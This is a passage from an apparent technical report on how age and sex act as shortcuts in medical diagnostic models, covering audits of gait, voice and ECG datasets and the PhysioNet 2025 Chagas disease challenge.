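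| Second-stage model | The main model's score, plus age and sex | A new prediction |
| Demographic branch | Age and sex to a small part of a network, the signal to a larger part | A joint set of features, from which the last layers make a prediction |
| Separate models | The clinical signal, with age deciding which model reads it | The prediction of that age group's model |
| Predicted demographics | The clinical signal alone | An estimated age or sex, which another model uses as a feature |

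In a weighted blend, the team usually picks the weight that gives the best validation score. Suppose it takes a weighted average of the log-odds from a voice model and an age model, each fitted to the data in the worked example. Giving each model half the weight produces the best ranking. In a population with an age gap of 0.5, the age model should get only a quarter of the weight, and with no gap it should get none. Cross-validation will still lead the team to choose a half, because the age gap is 1.5 in every fold. The team can easily undo the blend by setting the age model's weight to zero, which requires no retraining, although the voice model may still have learned to use signs of age in the recordings.

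A second-stage model can learn more complicated rules, such as trusting the main score less in older people. Many teams use decision trees for this stage. In *Predicting Chagas Disease from ECGs Using Simulator-Augmented DNN-Derived Abnormality Scores*, Hashimoto, Nonaka and Seita trained a network to score 15 ECG abnormalities, then gave those scores, age and sex to a random forest, which averages many trees. The forest was trained to detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. All its positive examples came from one dataset and all its negative examples from another, so any difference in age or sex between the datasets would have looked like a sign of disease.

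Trees cannot extend a trend beyond the ages in the training data. A tree sorts people by thresholds and gives everyone in the same final group the same prediction. If the participants were aged 45 to 80 and the highest age threshold is 72, a 95-year-old gets the prediction the tree learned from people aged 72 to 80, and a 25-year-old gets the one it learned from the youngest participants. Logistic regression instead extends its line indefinitely, so in the worked example a 95-year-old scores 6 points more than a 55-year-old. Neither method has data to support its predictions outside the training range.

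The same design can also repair a model if the team fits it to data from the target population. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method for finding subgroups in which a model has deteriorated and tests it on predictions of health insurance status. After finding such a subgroup, the paper used target data to fit a new model to the original predictions and the demographic variables, and applied that model only to the subgroup. Retraining the model for everyone made predictions worse in a different subgroup, where the original had been doing better.

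Age and sex are harder to isolate in a model with a demographic branch. In *Two-Stage Domain Adversarial Learning to Identify Chagas Disease from ECG*, Wang, Syversen and colleagues passed age and sex through a small network and joined the output to the features from an ECG network before the final layers. Those layers can combine age with any ECG feature, so there is no single age weight to inspect or reset. Their models scored 0.62 to 0.83 on local data but 0.23 to 0.34 on the competition's validation data. Every version they reported included the branch, so we can't tell from the results how much of the drop came from demographics.

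A branch also needs age and sex in the same form as in its training data. If one hospital codes women as 0 and men as 1 and another does the reverse, a model trained at the first will treat every woman at the second as a man, without producing an error message. Missing values are a more common problem. In the worked example, software that fills a blank age with zero puts the patient 5.5 standard deviations below the average control, and the age term then divides the predicted odds of disease by about 3,800. Any design that takes demographics as an input can fail in these ways.

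Gaps in demographic records are easy to find in public data. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues tested their models on two outside datasets in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026). One dataset had no ages, and the other lacked the patient's sex in 804 of its 2,298 records. They discarded those 804 records, but a clinic could not turn away patients because their sex was unrecorded.

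Training a separate model for each age group does not fully remove the shortcut. Each model compares only people of similar age, but it also learns the disease rate in its group. In the original invented dataset, the model for people under 60 would start from a risk of 11% and the model for older people from 82%. Two patients with equally ambiguous voices would get those two predictions, so age would still affect the ranking if the clinic put everyone on one list. The clinic could fix this by correcting each model for the disease rate in its age group, if it knew those rates.

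Dividing the data also leaves some models with very little data. In a group with 20 patients and 400 controls, a true AUROC of 0.760 could easily be measured as anything from about 0.65 to 0.87, so the team could hardly tell a good model from a poor one. Even a single model trained on all ages often does worse for ages with little data. *Accessible, At-Home Detection of Parkinson's Disease via Multi-task Video Analysis* (2024) reports more errors among people aged 30 to 50 and over 80 than among those aged 50 to 80, who made up 77% of the dataset. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found poorer results in under-represented younger and older patients.

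Such differences can have causes other than small numbers, and separate models can work when each group is large. Raumanns and colleagues found that their skin-lesion models did worse in older patients even when every age group was the same size, perhaps because wrinkles and pigment changes hide signs of disease. In the same study, models trained only on one sex gave the best results for that sex. Those training and validation sets each had more than 2,000 malignant lesions, far more than most clinical studies could supply for every decade of age.

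Errors in predicting demographics can grow in a new population. In the worked example, if the error in estimating age from the voice grows from 10 years to 15 in the clinic, perhaps because of different microphones, the AUROC falls from 0.849 to 0.814 even though the true age gap has not changed. If the age gap also disappears, the AUROC falls to 0.663.

Raumanns and colleagues measured how such errors depend on the training data. Their network predicted sex or age alongside malignancy as a training aid, not as an input to another model. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth. A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. When men and women were equally common in training, the score for predicting sex was about 0.24 for both. When 95% of the training patients were men, it was 0.001 for men and 0.959 for women,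 so the network was almost certain that nearly every woman was a man.

Age predictions were poor with all three training sets. The average error was 13.4 years when the training data was balanced, 15.3 years when most training patients were young and 14.3 years when most were old. Errors were largest in the age groups that were rare in training. A later model that used these estimates would therefore get the least accurate ages for the patients who differed most from the training population.

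## How much published diagnostic accuracy comes from demographics?

Nobody has measured this across the medical literature, and few studies report the figures needed to do so. In some audits of single datasets, age alone predicted the diagnosis as well as the main model did, while in others age and sex explained little of the model's accuracy.

Even for one dataset, the contribution of demographics is hard to express as a percentage. In the worked example, adding age to the voice signal raises the AUROC by 0.139, but adding the voice signal to age raises it by only 0.043, so the share credited to age depends on which is added first.

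A demographic baseline also doesn't show what information the main model uses. The model can match the baseline because it estimates age, or because it detects the disease itself and happens to be about as accurate as age. Distinguishing these cases requires further tests, such as scoring the model on a *matched test set*, in which people with and without the disease have similar demographics.

### Gait recordings

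Wang, Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy*, audited a public database that researchers often use to test whether computers can diagnose neurological diseases from how people walk. After excluding one faulty recording, they had 63 people: 15 with Parkinson's, 19 with Huntington's disease, 13 with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and 16 healthy controls. Each had walked for five minutes with force sensors under their feet. The median age was 35 among the controls, 47 in the Huntington's group, 62 in the ALS group and 68 in the Parkinson's group.

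The audit used 37 features covering how long each phase of a step lasts, how much the steps vary, how that variation is organised over time, and how the left foot differs from the right. Wang and colleagues used a random forest to assign each person to one of the four groups from these features, testing it on one person at a time after training it on the other 62. The AUROCs below are averages of four comparisons, each between one group and the other three.

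| Inputs | People | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 37 gait features | 63 | 0.832 (0.759–0.904) |
| Age, sex, height, weight and body mass index | 63 | 0.812 (0.739–0.879) |
| 37 gait features, adjusted for age and walking speed | 63 | 0.756 (0.658–0.848) |
| 28 gait features, without average durations | 63 | 0.755 (0.669–0.836) |
| 37 gait features, groups matched by age | 28 | 0.791 (0.651–0.915) |
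| 28 gait features, groups matched by age | 28 | 0.585 (0.443–0.715) |

The gait model easily passed a label-permutation test with 1,000 shuffles. But a model using only age, sex and three body measurements scored just 0.020 lower (confidence interval for the difference −0.086 to 0.120), so either set of inputs could be better. For Parkinson's, age alone scored 0.832, compared with 0.699 for the gait features.

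The records may contain errors. The controls' median height is 1.83 metres, although the database lists 14 of the 16 as women. Errors that differ between groups could also help predict the diagnosis.

The baseline had initially looked much weaker. Wang and colleagues first gave the five variables to a random forest, the type of model that had worked best on the gait data, and it scored 0.751. A logistic regression scored 0.812, which reduced the gait model's apparent advantage from 0.081 to 0.020. The chance of having each disease rises or falls fairly steadily with age and body size, and logistic regression captured these trends better than a forest, which can make only coarse splits with so few people and variables. Wang and colleagues then tried four types of model on every set of inputs and reported the best. A poorly chosen baseline model can hide a shortcut by making the main model's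 advantage look larger than it is.

They also tried two ways to remove the influence of age and walking speed from the gait features. The first, *residualisation*, fits a regression on the training data to predict each feature from age and speed, then keeps only the part the regression does not predict. The second deletes the nine features that measure average durations and step rate, because these depend heavily on speed. Both methods reduced the AUROC to about 0.755.

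Wang and colleagues group walking speed with the demographic variables, but it is a measurement of gait, and all three diseases can slow a person's walk. Adjusting for speed therefore removes some of the effect of the disease along with the effect of age, so the drop from 0.832 to 0.755 doesn't measure what demographics contributed.

Matching the groups by age avoided this problem but left only seven people in each. The 28 features without durations then scored 0.585, close to chance, while the full set of 37 still scored 0.791. Age cannot explain much of the higher score because it no longer differed between the groups, but walking speed, sex or body size could. With so few people, both scores are very uncertain.

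Huntington's disease was the exception. The gait features distinguished it from the other groups with an AUROC of 0.812, or 0.804 after residualisation, compared with 0.672 for age, sex and the body measurements. In the age-matched subset, the 28 features still scored 0.789 for Huntington's, compared with 0.469 for Parkinson's and 0.286 for ALS. The model relied mostly on irregular stride timing, which earlier research had linked to the disease. This result comes from 19 patients in one database, and nobody has repeated it elsewhere.

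Wang and colleagues repeated the Parkinson's part of the audit on another public database, with 63 patients and 47 controls. The two groups' median ages differed by only four years, so age alone scored 0.545, and age, sex and body measurements together scored 0.465. The gait model scored 0.828 (0.738–0.902) and walking speed alone scored 0.746 (0.654–0.833). The interval for the difference between the gait model and walking speed was −0.023 to 0.189.

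Wang and colleagues conclude that the same vulnerability reappeared through a different variable. But slow walking is a sign of Parkinson's, so the result could simply mean that walking speed captures much of what the sensors measure. A further test supports this reading. A model trained on the Parkinson's patients and controls in the original database scored 0.793 on the new one, where age hardly predicted the diagnosis. The evidence therefore does not fully support the claim in the paper's title that demographics account for most of the accuracy, though a database this small and unbalanced cannot show that gait separates the four groups either.

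### Voice recordings

Bridge2AI Voice, a public collection of recordings from five clinical sites in the United States and Canada, provides a close counterpart to the Parkinson's voice detector used as an example throughout this report. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* (Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues, 2026) audited the collection. The 106 people with Parkinson's averaged 72 years old, and the 147 controls averaged 45. A large neural network trained on the recordings scored 0.843, while age alone scored 0.875, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

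Age alone predicted the diagnosis as well as the network did in the full dataset, but the network had also learned something besides age. Among the 129 people aged 60 to 80, the average ages of patients and controls differed by only 1.4 years. Age alone scored 0.568 in this group, while the network scored 0.787 (0.695–0.863), so it kept most of its ability to tell patients from controls when their ages were similar. A network trained from scratch on the same 129 people scored 0.798.

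Some of the remaining performance may have come from differences between recording sites. All 62 Canadian participants had Parkinson's, so any audible difference between Canadian and American recordings would have helped the network. The network scored 0.726 among Americans aged 60 to 80. Shukla and colleagues consider this their least confounded estimate, though it comes from only 84 people.

They also examined a non-systematic sample of 13 published studies of Parkinson's detection from voice. Seven gave the ages of both patients and controls, and none reported a demographic baseline. AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.97 are common in this field, and readers usually cannot tell how much of such a score would remain if patients and controls were matched on demographics.

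Groups that a study reports as matched may still differ. Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026), in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, reanalysed 1,246 recordings from 68 people with and without chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which blocks airflow in the lungs. The original study described the groups as matched on gender and on age to within five years. But eight of the 37 controls had no patient within five years of their age, and the age gap between the groups was 0.73 standard deviations. Averaging over recordings instead of people had reversed the direction of the age difference, because some people made more recordings than others.

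Kafentzis and Arvaniti then repeatedly drew pairs of patients and controls of similar age. On these pairs, age alone scored 0.510, while voice models trained without age scored between 0.665 and 0.717. Voice models trained with age scored between 0.531 and 0.679, which fits the earlier calculation that an age term worsens performance once the age gap disappears. The best voice model's interval was 0.552 to 0.859, and the remaining signal could reflect recording conditions instead of lung disease.

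Recruitment can also create large differences that are not demographic. As part of the UK government's response to COVID-19, researchers collected recordings of speech, coughs and sharp breaths from 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive. A neural network predicted infection with an AUROC of 0.846 (0.838–0.854). When the researchers tested it on infected and uninfected people matched on age, gender and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.619 (0.594–0.644).

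Symptoms probably account for much of this drop. Many participants came from the national testing service, which mostly tested people because they felt ill. Others came from a survey of randomly chosen people, who took a test regardless of symptoms. The correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among the participants, compared with 0.15 in a general population the researchers used as an illustration.

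Another of their test sets helps separate symptoms from demographics. Infected and uninfected people in this set had the same age distribution and equal numbers of men and women, but 65% of the infected and only 20% of the uninfected had symptoms. The network scored 0.733, though age and sex could not have helped it. A model that used reported symptoms and demographics but no audio scored 0.757 on the same people, and adding the network's prediction raised this to 0.787.

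The audio therefore added little to a questionnaire. Unmeasured differences, such as background noise, might also have contributed to the 0.619 that remained after matching. The researchers counted 93 earlier papers on detecting COVID-19 from sound, and 44 of them reported scores above 0.90.

### The Parkinson's DREAM Challenge

*Crowdsourcing digital health measures to predict Parkinson's disease severity* (Sieberts, Schaff and colleagues, 2021) describes the Parkinson's Disease Digital Biomarker DREAM Challenge, an earlier open competition whose organisers tried to keep age from dominating the result. In one part, teams had to detect Parkinson's from phone motion-sensor data recorded in the mPower study while people walked and stood still. In the held-out test data, people with Parkinson's averaged 60.4 years old and controls 34.9. By the formula given earlier, age alone would have scored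 about 0.91.

The organisers therefore used a much smaller group, chosen mainly to minimise the age difference. They kept 112 people for training and 89 of the 1,984 in the test data for testing. On these 89, a baseline using age and gender scored 0.627 and the best entry scored 0.868.

Most entries did much worse. Teams submitted 36 sets of features, and the organisers trained the same standard models on each set plus age and sex. Only 14 entries beat the baseline, which used age and sex alone, and only two did so by a statistically significant margin. In the other 22, uninformative features may have worsened the models' predictions because the training set was so small. With only 89 people in the test set, a real improvement could also easily go undetected.

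The best entry is good evidence that the phones recorded something useful beyond age and gender. But balancing age did not remove every difference between the groups. People with Parkinson's completed more walking tests on average, so the number of recordings also helped predict the diagnosis. Sieberts and colleagues limited the influence of people with many recordings by taking the median of each feature for each person. They also found that the baseline outperformed all 14 of the better entries among people aged 75 and over, although this was the smallest age group.

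### Results that demographics did not explain

In *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict age and sex from about 840,000 ECGs, then retrained them to predict heart attacks. This method might seem to encourage an age shortcut. The retraining data came from consecutive visits to eight Swedish hospitals by people with chest pain, about 6% of whom were diagnosed with a heart attack within 30 days. Pre-training on age raised the best network's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.852.

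Some of that gain could have come from estimating patients' ages, since heart attacks were about 12 times as common in the oldest quarter of patients as in the youngest. Nyström and colleagues therefore combined each network's prediction with the patient's actual age and sex in a logistic regression. The score of the network without pre-training rose from 0.793 to 0.814, while that of the pre-trained network stayed almost the same, at 0.850. An advantage of 0.036 remained, so age and sex could account for only part of the original gain of 0.059. Pre-training also improved the best network's results within every age group and for both sexes.

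This experiment tests only the gain from pre-training, not the network's whole score, and the paper gives no demographic baseline. However, its heart attack rates for each quarter of the age range imply that age alone would score roughly 0.68. The networks clearly extracted much more than age from the ECGs. Nyström and colleagues also checked for a shortcut through the equipment, but the ECG machine's location, software version and identity predicted heart attacks no better than chance.

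In *Deep learning-based prediction of cervical canal stenosis from mid-sagittal T2-weighted MRI*, Rhee, Park and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect narrowing of the spinal canal in the neck. Their data came from 7,645 patients at one hospital. Patients with the condition were older on average (60.0 years versus 50.6) and more often male. Combining the predictions of four networks gave an AUROC of 0.95, and adding age and sex did not change this.

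The lack of improvement is weak evidence by itself. The networks might already have estimated age from the scans, and by the earlier formulas, even an age variable unrelated to the image signal would have raised the AUROC only from 0.95 to about 0.956. The size of the age difference is more convincing. The reported averages and spreads imply that age alone would give an AUROC of about 0.68, which is too low to explain 0.95.

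Even a large age gap between people with cancer and controls may not fully explain a test's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Urine Volatomic Assay for Multi-Cancer Detection* (2026) reports a cancer test based on volatile compounds in urine. The median age was 59 among people with cancer and 40 among controls, and age and sex together scored 0.814. The urine test scored 0.990 overall and 0.994 on a subset of 222 people matched to within three years of age.

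Something other than age distinguished the patients' urine samples from the controls', but it was not necessarily cancer. The test still scored 0.983 at the only site that supplied samples from both groups, so differences between sites are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, staff at that site could have collected or stored the two groups' samples differently.

### Why the results differ

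How participants were recruited largely determines how high a demographic baseline can score. In the gait and Bridge2AI datasets, the controls were healthy people, often decades younger than the patients. In the chest pain and neck scan datasets, people with and without the disease had come to the same hospitals for similar reasons. Age still predicted the diagnosis among them, but less strongly, and the relationship reflected the patients those hospitals see.

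Researchers can also recruit groups of similar ages from the start. In *Explainable machine learning for Alzheimer's disease characterization using small-sample EEG data* (2026), the average ages of people with Alzheimer's and healthy controls differed by only 1.5 years. A model using age and sex scored 0.58, compared with 0.912 for one using EEG recordings. The higher score is imprecise because the study had only 63 participants, but age is unlikely to explain it.

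The other influence is how directly the clinical data show the condition. A spine specialist labelled the neck scans by looking for narrowing in the same images that Rhee and colleagues gave to their networks, so the evidence for each label was visible in the input. Parkinson's affects a voice recording less directly, and ageing changes the voice too. Signs of age can therefore add more to the accuracy of a model trained on voices.

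*Deep-Learning Analysis of Peripheral Blood Smear for Prediction of Acute Inflammatory States* (2026) tests different conditions using the same kind of image. Its model beat a demographic baseline by 0.124 to 0.344 for six of eight outcomes, including septic shock and white-cell count, which both involve changes in the blood cells shown in the images. For diabetes, the model scored 0.638 on held-out patients, while the demographic baseline scored 0.676.

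## What happened in competitions that scored models on hidden data?

Competition organisers can keep test data secret and run every team's model on it themselves, which makes scores harder to inflate. In 2025, teams competed to detect Chagas disease from ECGs, and most models did far worse on one hidden group of patients than on the others. Many of the models used age and sex. The drop was probably due more to the stage of the disease than to demographics, but none of the entries described below included the experiment needed to settle this.

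### The PhysioNet Challenge 2025

Chagas disease can damage the heart years after infection, and the damage often changes the ECG. Antibody tests can confirm an infection, but Brazil can test only a small part of its population. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build models for choosing whom to test first. Of the 111 teams that entered, the organisers were able to score 65 on the hidden test data.

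The recordings came from six sources:

| Dataset | Use | Recordings | Share with Chagas disease | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15%, Brazil | Training | 335,621 | 1.9% | Patients' own reports |
| SaMi-Trop, Brazil | Training | 1,631 | 100% | Antibody tests |
| PTB-XL, Germany | Training | 21,779 | 0% | Assumed, because the disease is not endemic in Europe |
| REDS-II, Brazil | Hidden validation and test | 1,979 | 53% | Antibody tests |
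| SaMi-Trop 3, Brazil | Hidden test | 3,854 | 28.5% | Antibody tests |
| ELSA-Brasil, Brazil | Hidden test | 13,739 | 2.0% | Antibody tests |

The organisers wanted about 2% of the recordings in every hidden set to come from infected people. To reach that share in REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3, they made many slightly altered copies of the recordings from uninfected people. The totals Reyna and colleagues give in the longer version of their paper imply about 48 versions of each uninfected person's recording in the REDS-II test set, so that set contains far fewer original recordings than its total.

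The *Challenge score* is the share of infected people whom a model ranks in the top 5% of the dataset. The 5% cutoff is roughly the local testing capacity. Random ranking scores 0.05. A perfect model scores 1, because only about 2% of people are infected, so they all fit in the top 5%.

The median team scored 0.279 on the REDS-II validation data, to which teams could submit repeatedly. The median was 0.275 on the REDS-II test data, 0.236 on SaMi-Trop 3 and 0.100 on ELSA-Brasil. Of the 280 infected people in ELSA-Brasil, the median model would have found 28, compared with 14 by chance. The organisers had made the disease almost equally common in each dataset, so a change in prevalence cannot explain the drop in scores.

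### How much source and age could affect the score

Because the offline score counted only the infected people ranked in the top 5%, a model could have scored well just by recognising where a recording came from. A model that could only identify SaMi-Trop recordings would rank all 1,631 of them first and fill the rest of the top 5% at random from CODE-15%. That top 5% would include about 24% of the infected people in the pooled training data, nearly five times as many as chance. The model's AUROC would be only about 0.63, because most infected people in the training data came from CODE-15%.

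An age shortcut could also cause a large drop in score. If 2% of people had the disease, the earlier model of voice and age would have a Challenge score of about 0.52 with its original age gap of 1.5 standard deviations, but 0.13 with no age gap. The voice signal alone would score 0.25. Whether this happened with Chagas disease depends on the ages in each dataset.

*Screening for Chagas disease from the electrocardiogram using a deep neural network* (Jidling, Gedon and colleagues, 2023) reports ages for an earlier study that used several of the same cohorts. Its CODE data is the full collection that CODE-15% comes from. The last column below gives the AUROC calculated from the paper's figures with the formula for unequal spreads.

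| Dataset | Mean age, infected | Mean age, others | Approximate AUROC of age alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODE | 59 | 52 | 0.62 |
| REDS-II | 56.1 | 58.2 | 0.44 |
| ELSA-Brasil | 57.4 | 52.1 | 0.66 |

Infected people were older than uninfected people in CODE and ELSA-Brasil, but slightly younger in REDS-II. If a model had learned from CODE that older people are more likely to be infected, using age would have raised its score in ELSA-Brasil and lowered it in REDS-II. With an ECG signal of 1 standard deviation and the age weight that suits CODE, the simple model would score 0.27 in CODE, 0.22 in REDS-II and 0.28 in ELSA-Brasil. But the actual scores held up in REDS-II and collapsed in ELSA-Brasil.

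This is evidence against a simple age shortcut as the main cause of the fall, but it does not rule out every demographic effect. A network can combine age with ECG features in ways that a weighted sum cannot. The German data, which Jidling and colleagues did not use, could also have changed the link between age and infection for teams that relied on it heavily. The same calculation isn't possible for sex, because the counts and percentages that Jidling and colleagues report for it do not match.

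### Entries with and without age and sex

According to PhysioNet's competition page, *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, each record included the patient's age and sex where available. The organisers' example models used this information, and so did many teams.

In *Detecting Chagas Disease Using a Vision Transformer–based ECG Foundation Model*, the winning team of Van Santvliet, Nguyen and colleagues passed age and sex through a small network, whose output shifted and rescaled the features from a much larger ECG network. Their model scored 0.490 in cross-validation and 0.445 on the hidden validation data. It averaged 0.323 across the three hidden test sets but scored only 0.125 on one of them, ELSA-Brasil.

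Van Santvliet and colleagues were more concerned about cues from the recording equipment than about demographics. Mains electricity runs at 50 hertz in Germany and 60 in Brazil, so electrical hum in a recording can reveal the country. They added artificial hum at both frequencies during training and converted every recording to the same sampling rate. These and other changes raised the hidden validation score from 0.395 to 0.445 but the cross-validation score by only about 0.027, so a team using cross-validation alone would have underestimated the benefit.

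The fifth-placed entry, described in *Biomarker-Based Pretraining for Chagas Disease Screening in Electrocardiograms* (Stenhede and Ranjbar, 2026), did not use age or sex as inputs. The team first trained a network to predict blood test results from American patients' ECGs, then retrained it to detect Chagas disease. The retrained network scored 0.439 in cross-validation, 0.412 on the hidden validation data and 0.269 on the test data. Larger networks did better in cross-validation but not on the hidden validation data.

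The entry by Wang and colleagues, whose demographic branch was described earlier, finished seventh with 0.250. It ranked 21st on SaMi-Trop 3 but first on ELSA-Brasil, where it scored 0.164. The team used several additional ECG collections to train its network to suppress information about which dataset a recording came from. This may have helped on ELSA-Brasil, but the lead was small. A score of 0.164 corresponds to about 46 of the 280 infected people, compared with 35 for the overall winner, and a difference of 11 people could easily be due to chance.

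Wang and colleagues' results also illustrate the danger of choosing a model by its local score. Of the six versions they scored on the hidden validation data, the one with the lowest local score did best there, and the one with the highest did worst.

Haidamous, Hempel and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Chagas Disease from the ECG with Sharpness Aware Minimization*, report one of the largest drops in score. Their model turned age and sex into two short lists of numbers and combined them with features from an ECG network that another group had trained on over ten million recordings. The model scored 0.585 in cross-validation, 0.350 on the hidden validation data and 0.144 on the hidden test data, where it finished 35th.

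Part of this fall came from how the team labelled its training data. It treated 286 SaMi-Trop patients as uninfected because their ECGs were normal, although their blood tests were positive. It labelled every normal ECG in CODE-15% as negative and left the abnormal ones unlabelled. Cross-validation therefore measured how well the model separated abnormal ECGs in SaMi-Trop from normal Brazilian ECGs and German ones. This is easier than finding infected people in ELSA-Brasil, many of whom had no sign of heart disease.

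These labels also allowed a source shortcut. All the positive examples came from SaMi-Trop, so anything that identified SaMi-Trop would predict the label. Haidamous and colleagues trained their network to hide only whether a recording came from CODE-15% or the German data. They suggest instead that the result was poor because they had kept the weights of the large ECG network fixed, so it could not adapt to Brazilian recordings.

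Long, Gu and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning a Pretrained ECG Foundation Model for Chagas Disease Detection*, used the same ECG network, also with fixed weights, and added age and sex to its output. Their score fell from 0.353 in cross-validation to 0.108 on the hidden test data, which placed them 38th. In a two-dimensional map of the ECG features, the German recordings formed a separate cluster, while infected and uninfected Brazilians overlapped. They conclude that the model had learned a geographic shortcut, distinguishing Europe from Brazil instead of detecting the disease.

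The map shows that such a shortcut was possible, but not that the submitted model used it. The score of 0.353 came from a version trained only on the two Brazilian datasets, according to the team's comparison of training data. If the team submitted that version, it could not have learned that German patients are healthy, but it could still have learned to tell SaMi-Trop from CODE-15%. A version trained on SaMi-Trop and the German data scored only 0.119 in cross-validation.

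The table compares the five entries that received a hidden test score.

| Entry | Uses age and sex | Cross-validation or local score | Hidden validation | Hidden test | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Santvliet and colleagues | Yes | 0.490 | 0.445 | 0.323 | 1 |
| Stenhede and Ranjbar | No | 0.439 | 0.412 | 0.269 | 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | 0.627 | 0.338 | 0.250 | 7 |
| Haidamous and colleagues | Yes | 0.585 | 0.350 | 0.144 | 35 |
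| Long and colleagues | Yes | 0.353 | – | 0.108 | 38 |

Entries that used age and sex finished both first and near the bottom. The entry that didn't use them scored 39% lower on the hidden test than in cross-validation. The winner's score fell slightly less, by 34%, and the other three entries' scores fell much more. These comparisons are weak evidence of the effect of demographics, because the teams also used different networks, labels and training data.

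Two further entries compare designs more directly, though neither has a hidden test score. In *A ResNet with CBAM Attention Module Ensemble to Detect Chagas Disease*, Sanchez, Perez-Herrero and colleagues trained separate groups of networks for patients under and over 60. They reasoned that older hearts have more scarring and other diseases, which could make Chagas disease harder to recognise. After the same number of passes through the training data, this design scored 0.345 on the hidden validation data, compared with 0.351 for a single network. The age split brought no visible benefit, but the organisers' time limit had stopped training early, and they suspect that 60 was a poor cutoff.

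Hashimoto and colleagues, whose second-stage model was described earlier, tested a baseline that used only age and sex. It scored 0.087 with a random forest and 0.000 with XGBoost, another tree-based method. Adding the ECG abnormality scores raised the results to between 0.61 and 0.66. Based on the stated numbers of patients, about 8% of the data was positive, so only about 61% of the positives could fit in the top 5%. The models with ECG scores were therefore close to the highest possible score.

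Age and sex alone contributed little to the top of that ranking. However, the high scores could reflect differences between the Brazilian and German datasets as well as the disease. The team also did not report the ECG scores without age and sex, so the results do not show how much demographics added.

### Why demographics cannot be blamed for the fall

To measure what age and sex contributed, a team would have to train the same ECG model with and without them and score both versions on the hidden data. None of these seven entries reports that comparison. The results therefore don't show that demographics caused the scores to fall, particularly since the patients, equipment, labels and stage of disease all differed between the training data and ELSA-Brasil.

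Reyna and colleagues attribute the drop in scores on ELSA-Brasil mainly to the stage of disease. Its participants were largely free of symptoms, and an infection that has not damaged the heart may change an ECG very little. The REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3 datasets included many people with symptoms. According to figures in Jidling and colleagues, 43% of the infected people in REDS-II had heart disease caused by the infection, compared with 16% in ELSA-Brasil.

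By a rough calculation, the difference in disease stage could account for about four-fifths of the fall in the median score from 0.275 on the REDS-II test data to 0.100 on ELSA-Brasil. The calculation assumes that a model places infected people without heart disease in the top 5% no more often than chance, and that uninfected people in the two datasets get similar scores from the model. To score 0.275 on REDS-II, the model would have to place about 58% of infected people with heart disease in the top 5%. With the same detection rates, it would score 0.136 on ELSA-Brasil. If the model could detect some early infections, disease stage would account for less of the fall.

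Results from Jidling and colleagues' network support this explanation. The network used only the ECG, yet its AUROC fell from 0.80 on data like its training data to 0.68 on REDS-II and 0.59 on ELSA-Brasil. When they counted only people with Chagas heart disease as positive, the AUROC was 0.82 on REDS-II and 0.77 on ELSA-Brasil. The gap between the two cohorts narrowed from 0.09 to 0.05, although the ELSA-Brasil figure for heart disease comes from only 46 patients.

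A network given only ECGs can still estimate a patient's age, so this result does not rule out a demographic shortcut. Jidling and colleagues argue that their network was not using an unrelated cue, because heat maps highlighted parts of the heartbeat that Chagas disease affects. But they examined only 20 patients, all correctly classified, and a heat map cannot show whether the network used a highlighted feature as a sign of disease or of age.

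Label quality also differed between the training and hidden data. Stenhede and Ranjbar found 1,825 patients in CODE-15% with some ECGs labelled positive and others negative. Errors like these can make a model worse and its cross-validation score harder to interpret. The hidden labels were better, but those from ELSA-Brasil were less reliable than those from REDS-II. REDS-II required positive results on two different antibody tests, whereas ELSA-Brasil required only one, so some people counted as infected in ELSA-Brasil may not have had the disease.

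### Competitions on speech and skin images

Hidden data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. In the Chagas competition, the hidden recordings came from cohorts absent from the training data. If organisers instead split one collection at random, the shortcut still works on the hidden portion, as it does in cross-validation, no matter how carefully they protect the test labels.

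This risk arose in PREPARE, a competition sponsored by the US National Institute on Aging. In one part, teams had to detect cognitive decline and dementia from short speech recordings. The recordings came from several research collections in more than one language, and language, collection and diagnosis were correlated. A model could therefore improve its score by recognising the language or the recording conditions, much as the pneumonia network described earlier could by recognising the hospital.

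Education affects how people speak and how they perform on cognitive tests, but collections do not always record it. If a team estimates the missing values, the estimates may partly reveal which collection a recording came from, as the missing entries did in the two-hospital example.

The team that finished second in PREPARE trained its model to produce speech features independent of age and gender. This addressed two of the possible shortcuts, but such a model can still recognise which language is being spoken. The organisers later called for correlations of this kind to be corrected for, and researchers have since used the PREPARE data to test ways of reducing bias.

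The 2020 SIIM-ISIC challenge ranked models by AUROC on identifying melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble* (Ha, Liu and Liu, 2020) describes the winning entry, which averaged the predictions of many neural networks. Most used only the image, but a few also used information about the patient and the picture, including age, sex and the part of the body.

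Ha, Liu and Liu credit their win partly to combining very different models. Averaging models that make different mistakes can cancel out some of the errors, so a network that uses patient data can improve the combination even if it is no better on its own. They therefore used the data in only some models to add variety, not to protect against a change in population.

The extra inputs also included the number of photographs of each patient and the size of the image file. These inputs don't describe the patient's skin and could depend on how a particular clinic takes and stores photographs. They could improve predictions on hidden images from the same clinics but fail on images from other clinics.

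The winning entry scored 0.960 in cross-validation and 0.949 on the hidden test images, which came from the same collection as the training data. The small drop is good evidence that the team had not overfitted its training images, but it gives little indication of how well the model, or its use of age and sex, would work in a new clinic.

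## How can a team test whether a demographic variable is acting as a shortcut?

A team can run most tests for a demographic shortcut on data it already has. These tests measure how much a model's score depends on age, sex or race in that dataset, but the target population determines whether that dependence will cause problems.

Most of the numbers below come from the worked example, in which the model combines a voice signal with age and patients are 15 years older than controls.

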